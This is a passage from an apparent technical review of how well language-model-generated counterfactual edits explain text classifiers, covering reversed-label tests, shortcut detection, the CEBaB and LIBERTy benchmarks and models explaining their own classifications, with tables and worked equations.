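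One of the prompts they print apparently comes from this test. In its worked example, the "boring, blasphemous" review is labeled positive and the "fascinating, soulful" version is labeled negative. The review to be edited, which describes a horror film with a terrible script and idiotic acting, is also labeled positive, and the model has to edit it so that the label becomes negative. The model isn't told that the labels are reversed, so it has to infer this from the example and the review's own label.

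The table compares the flip rates with those for the accurate BERT classifier. With validation, the model writes five versions and the classifier checks them.

| | BERT, normal labels | Logistic regression, reversed labels | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, important words | 0.86 | 0.16 | −81% |
| Llama 2 7B, validation | 0.94 | 0.44 | −53% |
| Llama 2 7B, both | 0.97 | 0.38 | −60% |
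| Llama 3.1 8B, important words | 0.94 | 0.28 | −70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, validation | 0.99 | 0.76 | −23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 1.00 | 0.46 | −54% |
| GPT-4o-mini, important words | 0.97 | 0.38 | −61% |
| GPT-4o-mini, validation | 0.99 | 0.79 | −20% |
| GPT-4o-mini, both | 0.99 | 0.54 | −45% |

The last column gives relative changes in flip rate, following Nguyen and colleagues, who print them as decimals such as −0.81. That figure means Llama 2's rate with important words fell by 81% of its original value, or 70 percentage points, though it is easy to mistake for the difference between the two flip rates.

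All nine rates fell, and they fell least with validation alone. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on knowledge stored in their parameters. On this view, the edits worked for accurate classifiers because those classifiers mostly agree with common sense, and the models failed when the classifier didn't. The researchers recommend testing every prompting method on both a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy classifier.

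Research on other tasks has found similar results. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave language models multi-step reasoning problems with a premise that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. The models often ignored the premise and used only what they had learned. Further training on such problems didn't reliably fix this and often damaged the models' existing knowledge.

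### Why the reversed classifier is a poor test of faithfulness

The flip rates show that the models had trouble with reversed labels. They don't show that the models were wrong about which words matter to the classifier, because reversing the labels doesn't change which words matter. Write the two labels as $y_i=+1$ and $y_i=-1$. Logistic regression typically chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

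$$\sum_i\log\Big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\Big)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $x_i$ lists the features of text $i$ and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large weights. If every $y_i$ changes sign, changing the signs of $w$ and $b$ gives exactly the same total. The best solution for reversed labels is therefore the normal solution with every sign reversed. "Terrible" has as much influence as before, but in the opposite direction.

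Write $f$ for the normal classifier and $f_{\text{rev}}$ for the reversed one. Apart from exact ties,

$$f_{\text{rev}}(x')\neq f_{\text{rev}}(x)\iff f(x')\neq f(x)$$

Any edit that flips a classifier also flips the same classifier with its labels reversed. A language model told to "make this bad review good" would therefore have the same flip rate on both, even with no information about either. The reversal causes difficulty only because the prompt calls the target label "negative". If the model interprets that word literally, it may keep the complaints or replace them with new ones, and the label will stay the same.

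Success on this test would be weak evidence of faithfulness too. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model able to explain this classifier would be faithful to any classifier. But the toy classifier relies mostly on ratings, and "Great film, 8/10" would also flip a version with reversed labels. The edit would be just as misleading about the adjective's role.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured how strongly label names affect models of this size. He had Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the reversed-label test, classify IMDB reviews using labelled examples in the prompt. It gave 94.7% of the reviews their normal label after one correctly labelled example, 89.8% after one reversed example and 48.4% after eight reversed examples. With eight, the model was about as likely to use the normal label as the reversed one.

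The prompt that Nguyen and colleagues print also has one reversed example. On this evidence, one example is rarely enough to make Llama 3.1 use "negative" as the label for good reviews, at least when it classifies text. Editing may be somewhat easier, because the prompt also gives the reversed label of the review that the model has to edit.

The share of important words changed also suggests that some edits failed to flip the label because the replacements expressed the same opinion as the original words. With the word list alone, Llama 3.1 changed 47% of the important words but flipped only 28% of the labels. With validation alone, it changed 19% of the important words and flipped 76% of the labels.

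Validation can succeed without the model consistently interpreting the labels correctly. If the five attempts were independent, a flip rate of 0.76 would require each to succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.76)^{1/5}\approx0.25$$

Since attempts at the same review tend to fail together, the average success rate for single attempts is probably somewhat higher. Either way, with the classifier's help, a model that is usually wrong about the target can flip three quarters of the labels.

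Part of the drop may also come from the change of classifier. BERT takes word order and context into account, while a logistic regression usually works from word counts. Changing a review's conclusion might flip BERT's label but barely change a score summed over 230 words. Testing a normal logistic regression would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of classifier, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for one.

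They don't report results for MICE, FLARE or the plain one-shot prompt in this test either. MICE would probably work well with the reversed labels, since its editor can train on the classifier's predicted labels and would learn from thousands of reviews that "negative" goes with praise. FLARE would have trouble starting, because its developers discard misclassified texts, which would remove 83% of the reviews with a classifier that is 17% accurate.

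The experiment would be better with neutral label names. If the prompt called the labels "A" and "B" and gave a few examples of each, the models' associations with "positive" and "negative" would no longer interfere. This change would still not test whether the edits show which words the classifier uses. Testing that requires the two classifiers to rely on different features, as in the planted-phrase test.

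### Removing one suspected shortcut at a time

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the closest recent work, used prompted edits to find out which shortcuts a classifier relies on. A shortcut is a surface pattern that goes with a label in the training data but has no logical connection to it. For example, in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, pairs with the word "never" are more often contradictions. A classifier trained on MNLI may or may not use the word.

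Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the training data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the true label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on its earlier attempts.

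For a pattern that goes with label $y_k$, they measure

$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x')-p(y_k\mid x)$$

which is the change in the classifier's probability for that label. If the average falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant, they count the classifier as relying on the pattern.

Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The three patterns that only BERT relied on were linked to contradiction. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was a strong clue in the data.

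GPT-4o had no more access to the classifiers' weights than FLARE does, yet the method found differences between two classifiers trained on the same data. This worked because each edit targets a named pattern and the method uses the classifier's response even when the label stays the same. The one-word edits distinguished the two toy classifiers in the same way.

On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight word patterns from IMDB and five from SST-2, and found that BERT relied on none of them. They consider this the correct result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures, not shortcuts. BERT may still use these words, since the edits had to keep the true label. Removing one complaint therefore usually meant writing another, so BERT's prediction wouldn't be expected to change. The result doesn't contradict the finding about ratings, because it concerns sentiment words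 and a different classifier.

The edits are not perfectly controlled. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the true label. When a text contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava also studied shortcuts that occur naturally. They chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier researchers had identified shortcuts that each uses, so the correct answer was approximately known even though the shortcuts were not planted.

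### Shortcuts of a set strength

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses data sets with planted shortcuts, whose strength the researchers set in advance. A language model later edits the shortcut in each test text. In a task involving professions, for example, it changes the gender of the person described. Automatic checks reject an edit if the gender markers are wrong or if the edited text is less than 0.75 or more than 1.30 times as long as the original. But the editor's instructions specify the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't test whether an editor can find one.

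A test designed for medical images would also suit text. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The training used ten levels of correlation, from 0.50 to 0.95, between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers then changed the apparent view in each test image and compared the effect on the predictions with that of random changes to the images. The comparison showed that the classifiers relied on the view, which their accuracy scores had not revealed.

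None of these studies tests MICE or FLARE on a text classifier with a planted flaw. Researchers could do this by planting a phrase like the one in RACE in several training sets and varying how well it predicts the answer, with one set in which it does not predict the answer at all. They would first measure how often the phrase changes each classifier's answer, then count how often it appears in each method's edits. An editor could learn to write the phrase from the training data even if the classifier had no reason to use it, so the classifier trained with the uninformative phrase would provide the baseline that the original MICE test lacks.

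## Tests against human-written counterfactuals

Planting a flaw tells researchers what a correct explanation should find, but only for a classifier they have altered. For an ordinary classifier, they can have people rewrite a text to change one aspect of it, then run the classifier on both versions. The difference in output shows how much that aspect affects the classifier's output for that text. Researchers can then score an explanation method by how closely it estimates this difference.

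### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such rewrites in *CEBaB* for 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The rewrites cover four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown, meaning the review doesn't reveal it. A crowd worker received a review and a goal, such as changing the service from negative to positive, and had to leave everything else as it was. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter".

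CEBaB has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each text for the concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the concept now had the intended value.

The classifiers predict the star rating. Even a small shift in the predicted probabilities counts as an effect, so these rewrites, unlike MICE's edits, don't have to change the predicted label.

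### The effect of one concept on one review

Let $f(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the five ratings. If $x'$ is the rewritten review, the effect of the change is

$$u=f(x')-f(x)$$

Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
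| Original (rude waiter) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Human rewrite (friendly waiter) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Effect $u$ | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.15 | +0.45 |
| Estimate $v$ from a language model's rewrite | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

The last row comes from an explanation method that never sees the human rewrite. It has a language model write its own version and runs the classifier on that. Three measures compare the estimate with the reference:

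$$\|u-v\|\qquad\quad 1-\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\qquad\quad \big|\,\|u\|-\|v\|\,\big|$$

The first, the L2 distance, reflects both the direction and the size of the effect and is 0.12 here. The second, the cosine distance, reflects only the direction. It is about 0.001 because the estimate moves probability between the ratings in nearly the right proportions. The third is the difference between the overall sizes, 0.53 and 0.41, so it is also 0.12.

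The average effects over many reviews describe the classifier's general behavior. When the opinion of the food changed from negative to positive, the rating predicted by a BERT classifier rose by 1.90 stars on average, and the rating people gave rose by 1.84. The increases for BERT and people were 1.42 and 0.98 for service, 1.27 and 0.93 for ambiance, and 0.75 and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but service and ambiance apparently affect BERT's ratings more than people's.

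### Rewriting a review or finding a similar one

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues used CEBaB to test two ways of estimating these effects. In the first, a researcher names a concept and its new value, and a language model rewrites the review while holding the other concepts fixed. They tried ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with and without worked examples, and a small T5 model fine-tuned on CEBaB's human rewrites.

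Matching requires less computation. To estimate the effect of good service, it searches existing reviews for one that has good service and otherwise resembles the original, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two. For the lobster review, "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" is a suitable match because both reviews are positive about the food and ambiance and neither mentions noise. A simple version picks any review with the same predicted values for the other three concepts. This version had already outperformed almost all of the more elaborate methods that Abraham and colleagues tested.

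Gat and colleagues improved on it by training a model to judge similarity. The model learns to place a review close to ChatGPT's correct rewrites of it, a little further from suitable matches, and further still from rewrites that changed the wrong concept. Because ChatGPT is needed only during training, explaining 100 reviews takes 0.27 seconds, compared with about 245 seconds if ChatGPT rewrites each one.

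They explained five classifiers: fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, and two Llama 2 chat models that were prompted to rate the reviews. The table gives the average error (lower is better) over the five classifiers, the three measures and 24 kinds of change, six for each concept.

| Where the comparison text comes from | Error with one text | Error with ten texts averaged |
|---|---|---|
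| T5 fine-tuned on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three worked examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly better than matching, and these six methods ranked in the same order for all five classifiers when measured by L2 distance with one text. The small T5 model beat ChatGPT, but it had been trained on rewrites by the same pool of crowd workers who wrote the reference texts, so it may have learned their habits as well as how to change one concept.

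The quality of a match depends on the candidates available. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites themselves to the candidate pool, the trained model's error fell to 0.09. Those rewrites wouldn't exist in practice, but the result shows that the model can usually find a good match when the pool contains one.

They built a second test from tweets, with the writer's age, gender and job as the concepts. The average error was 0.39 for ChatGPT's rewrites and 0.59 for the trained matching model. This is weaker support for rewriting because GPT-4 wrote the reference texts. ChatGPT may have done well partly because it edits like GPT-4, which is also an OpenAI model.

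### The argument that approximate counterfactuals are faithful

Gat and colleagues also prove a theorem about explanations of this kind. Suppose a concept $C$ could change from $c$ to $c'$. Write $x_{c'}$ for the perfect counterfactual, the text that would have existed if the concept had had the value $c'$, and $\tilde{x}_{c'}$ for an approximation, such as a language model's rewrite. The argument has five steps:

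1. The thing to be explained is the average effect of the concept on the classifier, $E(C)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_{c'})-f(x_c)]$.
2. The classifier's output for an approximation is its output for the perfect counterfactual plus an error, $f(\tilde{x}_{c'})=f(x_{c'})+\epsilon$, and the error averages zero.
3. The explanation method reports the average of $f(\tilde{x}_{c'})-f(\tilde{x}_c)$ over a set of texts.
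4. Since the errors average zero, the expected value of the report is exactly $E(C)$.
5. If the expected report is higher for one change than for another, the true effect is therefore higher too.

They call the property in the last step order-faithfulness and consider it a minimum requirement for any faithful explanation. An order-faithful method ranks concepts correctly on average, but its estimate for a particular review may be inaccurate, and a ranking from a small sample may be wrong.

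The second half of the theorem concerns methods that use only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the values of one concept. Suppose restaurants with good service nearly always have good food. A classifier that responds only to food will then give higher ratings to reviews that praise the service, and a method that compares averages will report an effect of service that doesn't exist. Gat and colleagues show that for any such method, there is a second situation with a hidden common cause, where the observed data look the same but the ranking of two effects is reversed. The method gives the same result in both situations, so it must rank the effects wrongly in one of them.

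The first half depends almost entirely on step 2, which is an assumption. Nothing in the proof shows that a language model's errors average zero. If they average $b_1$ for one concept and $b_2$ for another, the expected difference between the two reports is

$$E(C_1)-E(C_2)+(b_1-b_2)$$

Bias in the estimated effects leaves the ranking of concepts unchanged if it is equal for every concept, but unequal bias can reverse the order. The BERT classifier's average effects for service and ambiance were only 0.15 stars apart. If a language model exaggerated only the effect of ambiance, by 0.2 stars, it would rank ambiance above service. This could happen if it added a compliment about the food whenever it praised the decor.

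Averaging several rewrites reduces random error but not bias. If ChatGPT's errors had been independent across rewrites, averaging ten would have cut the L2 error to about a third. With worked examples, the error for DistilBERT fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. Some of the remaining error may come from the human rewrite, which is only one of many possible ones. The rest suggests that ChatGPT's rewrites of a given review tend to err in the same direction. The theorem only requires errors to cancel out across reviews, which these could still do.

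### Naming a concept and guessing the cause

These results and the finding that prompted models struggle when a classifier's labels are reversed can both hold, because the language model is used differently in each case. In FLARE, it predicts which features mattered, and its edit is the explanation. In the CEBaB experiments, the investigator names the concept, the language model only generates a text, and the classifier's response is the explanation.

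Reversing a classifier's labels therefore only reverses the sign of each measured effect. If making the waiter in a review friendlier raises the normal classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.4, the same change lowers the reversed classifier's by 0.4. Both measurements are correct, and the language model doesn't need information about which classifier it is helping to explain.

The method can also distinguish the two toy classifiers, because any competent language model can change only the rating or only the adjective when asked. But FLARE may well change both words together, because nobody asks for these separate edits.

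The drawback is that somebody has to think of the concept first. A researcher who tested a film-review classifier for acting, plot and music would learn nothing about its reliance on ratings, which MICE revealed without anyone suggesting it.

### Changes that nobody asked for

A rewrite can change more than the named concept. If a language model makes the waiter friendly and also turns "excellent lobster" into "perfect lobster", the measured effect of service includes some effect of food. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. It reports that language models' rewrites made unintended changes, such as to grammar or tone, and that these changes affected the scores. Reading the rewrites is a good way to confirm the intended change, but it doesn't reliably catch the others. The method therefore tries to construct pairs that differ only in the intended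 attribute, even when the rewrites are imperfect.

Human rewrites can also change more than the intended concept. CEBaB's labels cover four concepts, so they don't record changes in length or style. Many of the workers' edits also replaced a large part of the review.

It is also not always clear what a rewrite should leave unchanged. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. A cough can cause a sore throat, so a milder cough might mean a milder sore throat too. A rewrite used to measure the cough's direct effect on a diagnosis should keep the throat symptoms the same, while one used to measure the total effect should ease them as much as a milder cough would. When they told GPT-4 that the cough could affect the throat, it clearly eased the throat symptoms in one of the two rewrites printed in the paper but changed them little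 in the other. They acknowledge that language models may get such knock-on effects wrong.

### A newer benchmark reverses the ranking

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human rewrites with synthetic texts. They wrote equations, with some random noise, that calculate each concept's value from the values of others, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text of 300 to 350 words. The three datasets consist of interviews with nurses, health-forum posts and personal statements by job applicants. In the nurse dataset, the classifier predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work.

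To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text from the same template and personal details. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because the equations make department depend partly on gender.

The tests covered explanations of five classifiers, including GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the rewrites. The error is the average of the same three measures as before. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises a probability more, so guessing would score about 0.5.

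| | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a model fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Here, rewriting did worse than every kind of matching and ranked effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB overstated language models' performance because it measured how well they imitate human editors, and the models edit texts much as people do. On this view, Gemini failed because its edits reflected its own assumptions about how the concepts are related.

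That criticism is only partly fair to CEBaB, because its reference values are still a real classifier's responses to texts in which people confirmed the change. The new benchmark's task is also harder. The prompt given to Gemini listed the other concepts that a change of gender could affect, such as the nurse's department, but didn't specify how they would change. Matching has an advantage here because its candidates come from the same artificial world as the reference texts, and GPT-4o wrote both.

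A comparison of prompts on the job applications supports this reading. Gemini did best when told to keep all other concepts fixed (error 0.54, order score 0.58). It did slightly worse (0.57 and 0.54) with the prompt that let dependent concepts change, which Toker and colleagues describe as the best and used in their main experiments. Gemini's predictions of knock-on effects apparently added more error than they removed. The difference is too small to affect the overall ranking.

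The best type of matching also depends on the benchmark. A model fine-tuned to predict the label gave the best matches here, but a similar one did no better than random choice on CEBaB when each method used a single match. Its lowest error was 0.16, for a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier almost identical to the model that chose the matches. For GPT-4o, the error was 0.48.

A rewrite that changes only the gender is the right test of whether a hiring classifier responds to gender itself, even if it scores badly against a total effect. Measuring how the classifier's decisions would differ if gender also affected applicants' education and experience requires a rewrite that includes those changes, which a language model can't work out from a single application.

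## Experiments in which a language model explains its own classification

In most of the experiments so far, a language model wrote edits to explain a separate classifier that it knew little about. Researchers can also ask a large language model to classify texts and then explain its own labels. The editor and the classifier are then the same model, so it might have information about the classifier that the prompt doesn't contain.

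### Three steps and a new conversation

The model first labels a text. It then edits the text so that its own label should change, and finally it labels the edited text. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model as classifier and $G_\theta$ for the model as editor, then

$$x'=G_\theta\big(x,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

and the edit succeeds if $f_\theta(x')\neq f_\theta(x)$. Several papers, including the one by Kalyvas and colleagues, call the share of successes faithfulness, but it is the flip rate and therefore measures fidelity. In an example from their prompts, a model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative. It then rewrites the sentence to call the movie engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising, and labels the result positive. The edit reverses every judgement in the sentence, so it doesn't show which of them the model relied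 on.

In the last step, the model should classify the edited text in a new conversation. If it can still see its first label and the instruction to change it, it may repeat that label or give the target label without properly considering the edited text.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets, including film-review sentences (SST2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and school maths problems (GSM8K). An edit counted as successful only if the model gave the edited text the target answer.

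| Share of edits that get the target answer | SST2: new conversation | SST2: history kept | MNLI: new conversation | MNLI: history kept | Maths: new conversation | Maths: history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 32% | 61% | 45% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 86% | 87% | 69% | 13% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 82% | 58% | 86% | 6% | 52% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 99% | 84% | 98% | 0% | 86% |
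| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 100% | 91% | 91% | 2% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 99% | 23% | 29% | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 54% | 72% | 95% | 3% | 54% |

On the maths problems, keeping the conversation history raised every model's score, in one case from 0% to 86%. The models were probably repeating the target answer, which was still in the conversation. In one problem, a box of sweets ends up weighing 16 pounds. A Llama model had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new conversation, the model answered 26.

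On the classification tasks, the conversation history could raise or lower the score. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 38 points on film-review sentences and rose by 23 on sentence pairs. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct a score from a continued conversation.

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures for new conversations, the larger model did better than a smaller one from the same developer in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5, with one tie. This suggests that the larger models tend to succeed more often, although the researchers write that the smaller ones do.

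The high scores on film-review sentences also came with large edits. For successful edits, the average edit distance was 42% to 80% of the text's length, depending on the model. As is usual with free text, the smallest edit that would have worked is unknown.

### Edits that flip and edits that are small

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using inputs with only a few possible values. In one task, the model reads a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and decides whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. The model labels all 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers can look up the nearest house with the other label. In the other two tasks, the model predicts a person's income from age and education, and heart disease from four facts about a patient.

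The distance between two inputs $z$ and $z'$ with $p$ features is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

Going from three bedrooms to four, on a scale from one to five, gives a distance of one quarter divided by four features, or about 0.06. If $z^*$ is the nearest input with the other label, the excess distance of an edit $z'$ is

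$$d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$$

An excess of 0 means that no smaller edit would have worked. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, with two prompts. One asked for an edit that would change the model's answer, and the other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to compute the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, and the excess covers only edits that flipped the label.

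| | Plain prompt: flip rate | Plain prompt: excess | "Smallest edit" prompt: flip rate | "Smallest edit" prompt: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With the plain prompt, the models nearly always flipped their label but changed far more than necessary. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This change would flip the label of almost any classifier that expects larger houses to cost more, so it reveals very little about o3.

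When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the label. Mayne and colleagues point out that a small edit can succeed just because the original text was already close to the point where the label changes. The low excess in the last column therefore doesn't mean that the models knew where that point was. Across all models and tasks, the edit was the smallest possible one in only 15% of cases with this prompt, and in 3% with the plain prompt.

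A failed edit is worse than an uninformative one if somebody acts on it. For example, a doctor may rely on an explanation that a lower blood pressure would have changed the model's prediction, even though the model would still predict heart disease at that pressure.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable labels explain little, since 91.4% of the failed income edits by Llama 3.3 70B also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with the distance formula can't be the main cause either, because the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four houses 98% to 100% of the time but still failed at the actual task.

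The most likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while editing houses. The reasoning compared distances correctly, but it often referred to the classifier as a different model and never covered whether DeepSeek-R1's own answer would change. A prompt with explicit steps for predicting its own answers raised the model's flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

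The models also had no chance to check their edits. A search would let them do so. Starting from an edit that changes more than it needs to, the model could label the point halfway back to the original, then keep halving the interval in which the label changes, much as MICE adjusts the share of words it masks. Four labels would narrow that interval to one sixteenth of the original distance. The resulting edit might not be the smallest, but the model would have confirmed that it changes the label.

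### The effect of model size

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong rank correlation (0.87) between size and flip rate in ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, each doubling in size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher.

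The two findings are compatible because all of Mayne's open models had at least 27 billion parameters, while much of the improvement in the newer study occurs below that size. With the plain prompt, Qwen's flip rate on film reviews rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion and 92% at 32 billion, but only to 94% at 72 billion. On sentence pairs, it fell slightly between the two largest models. The 12 points are an average over the sizes tested, and larger models can't keep improving at that rate because a flip rate can't exceed 100%.

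The effect also depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' FitCF experiments, where models edited and classified AG News articles, Qwen2.5 72B flipped far fewer labels than Llama 3 8B.

A larger model could have a higher flip rate even if it used no information about itself. As with FLARE, an edit that changes the true label also flips the prediction if the classifier labels both versions correctly. In these experiments, a larger model is both a better editor and a better classifier, so this can happen more often.

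The plain prompt in this study gives the model little reason to use such information. It describes the text as one that "was classified" a certain way and asks for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, without mentioning that the model is the classifier. The researchers also tried a version in which the model edits the text in the same conversation as its first label. This gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. The model still labelled the edit in a new conversation, so it couldn't just repeat the target.

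### Asking for the evidence first

In a third version, the model lists the words behind the label and then changes as few of them as possible, as in FIZLE's guided prompt and the last two steps of FLARE. Kalyvas and colleagues compared the edits with passages that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. If $TP$ is the number of changes inside the marked passages and $FP$ the number outside them, the score is

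$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The table gives the film-review results for the models with at least 7 billion parameters. Closeness is 1 minus the normalized edit distance, so higher values mean smaller edits.

| Film reviews | Flip rate: plain | Flip rate: evidence first | Closeness: plain | Closeness: evidence first | Human match: plain | Human match: evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
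| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

For all six models, asking for the evidence first made the edits smaller and closer to the human reasons. It lowered the flip rate of the three largest Qwen models by 7 to 11 points but raised it for the other three. Over all ten models and both tasks, the average flip rate was 0.63 with evidence first, 0.62 with the plain prompt, and 0.65 when the model could see its first label while editing. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the evidence-first prompt lowers faithfulness, but this is too general given these averages. They are more accurate in the abstract, where they say only that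 the prompt doesn't consistently improve faithfulness.

Results from the large Qwen models show why resemblance to human reasons is a poor test of an explanation. With Qwen2.5 32B, one prompt raised the human match from 0.43 to 0.60 but lowered the flip rate from 0.92 to 0.82, so its edits failed more than twice as often. Someone who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred that prompt.

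The toy classifiers from the first section show the problem more directly. Suppose an annotator marks "Bad" as the reason why "Bad film, 3/10" is negative. "Great film, 3/10" then gets a perfect score of 1, although it doesn't flip the classifier that relies mostly on ratings. "Bad film, 8/10" flips that classifier but gets a score of 0. The two edits also score 1 and 0 for the classifier that ignores ratings, because the score doesn't depend on the classifier.

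A low human match can therefore be the most useful result, since it may reveal that a model decides for a bad reason. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that human match rose with model size (rank correlation 0.78), which they take as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. It could equally mean that larger models are better at finding what people consider important, regardless of what caused the label.

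The flip rate is also an imperfect way to compare the two prompts, because smaller edits tend to flip the label less often. Comparing edits of the same size would be fairer.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, had a language model write a counterfactual before naming the words most important to its classification. They tested those words by masking them and having the model fill the gaps with words meant to flip the label. For film-review sentences, replacing GPT-4o's top word flipped 69% of labels when it had written a counterfactual first and 62% when it hadn't. Most of the other gains were smaller, and each test used only 100 texts, so the benefit is uncertain.

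Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, rather than look for human-like reasons in it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped both people and language models predict the answers to altered questions. The benefit varied with how the researchers altered the questions.

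### Training a model to explain itself

Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to provide training that does. Because nobody can write down the true explanation of a model's decision, they built approximate ones from its behaviour. They found the most influential word in each text by blanking out one word at a time and measuring how far the probability of the model's label fell. In "I hate waking up early", that word is presumably "hate". The model then proposes a replacement that suits its second most likely label, such as "love", and the edited text is used as a training example. Doi and colleagues trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples for each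 task. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model wouldn't lose its other skills. The table gives flip rates for edits that changed exactly one word.

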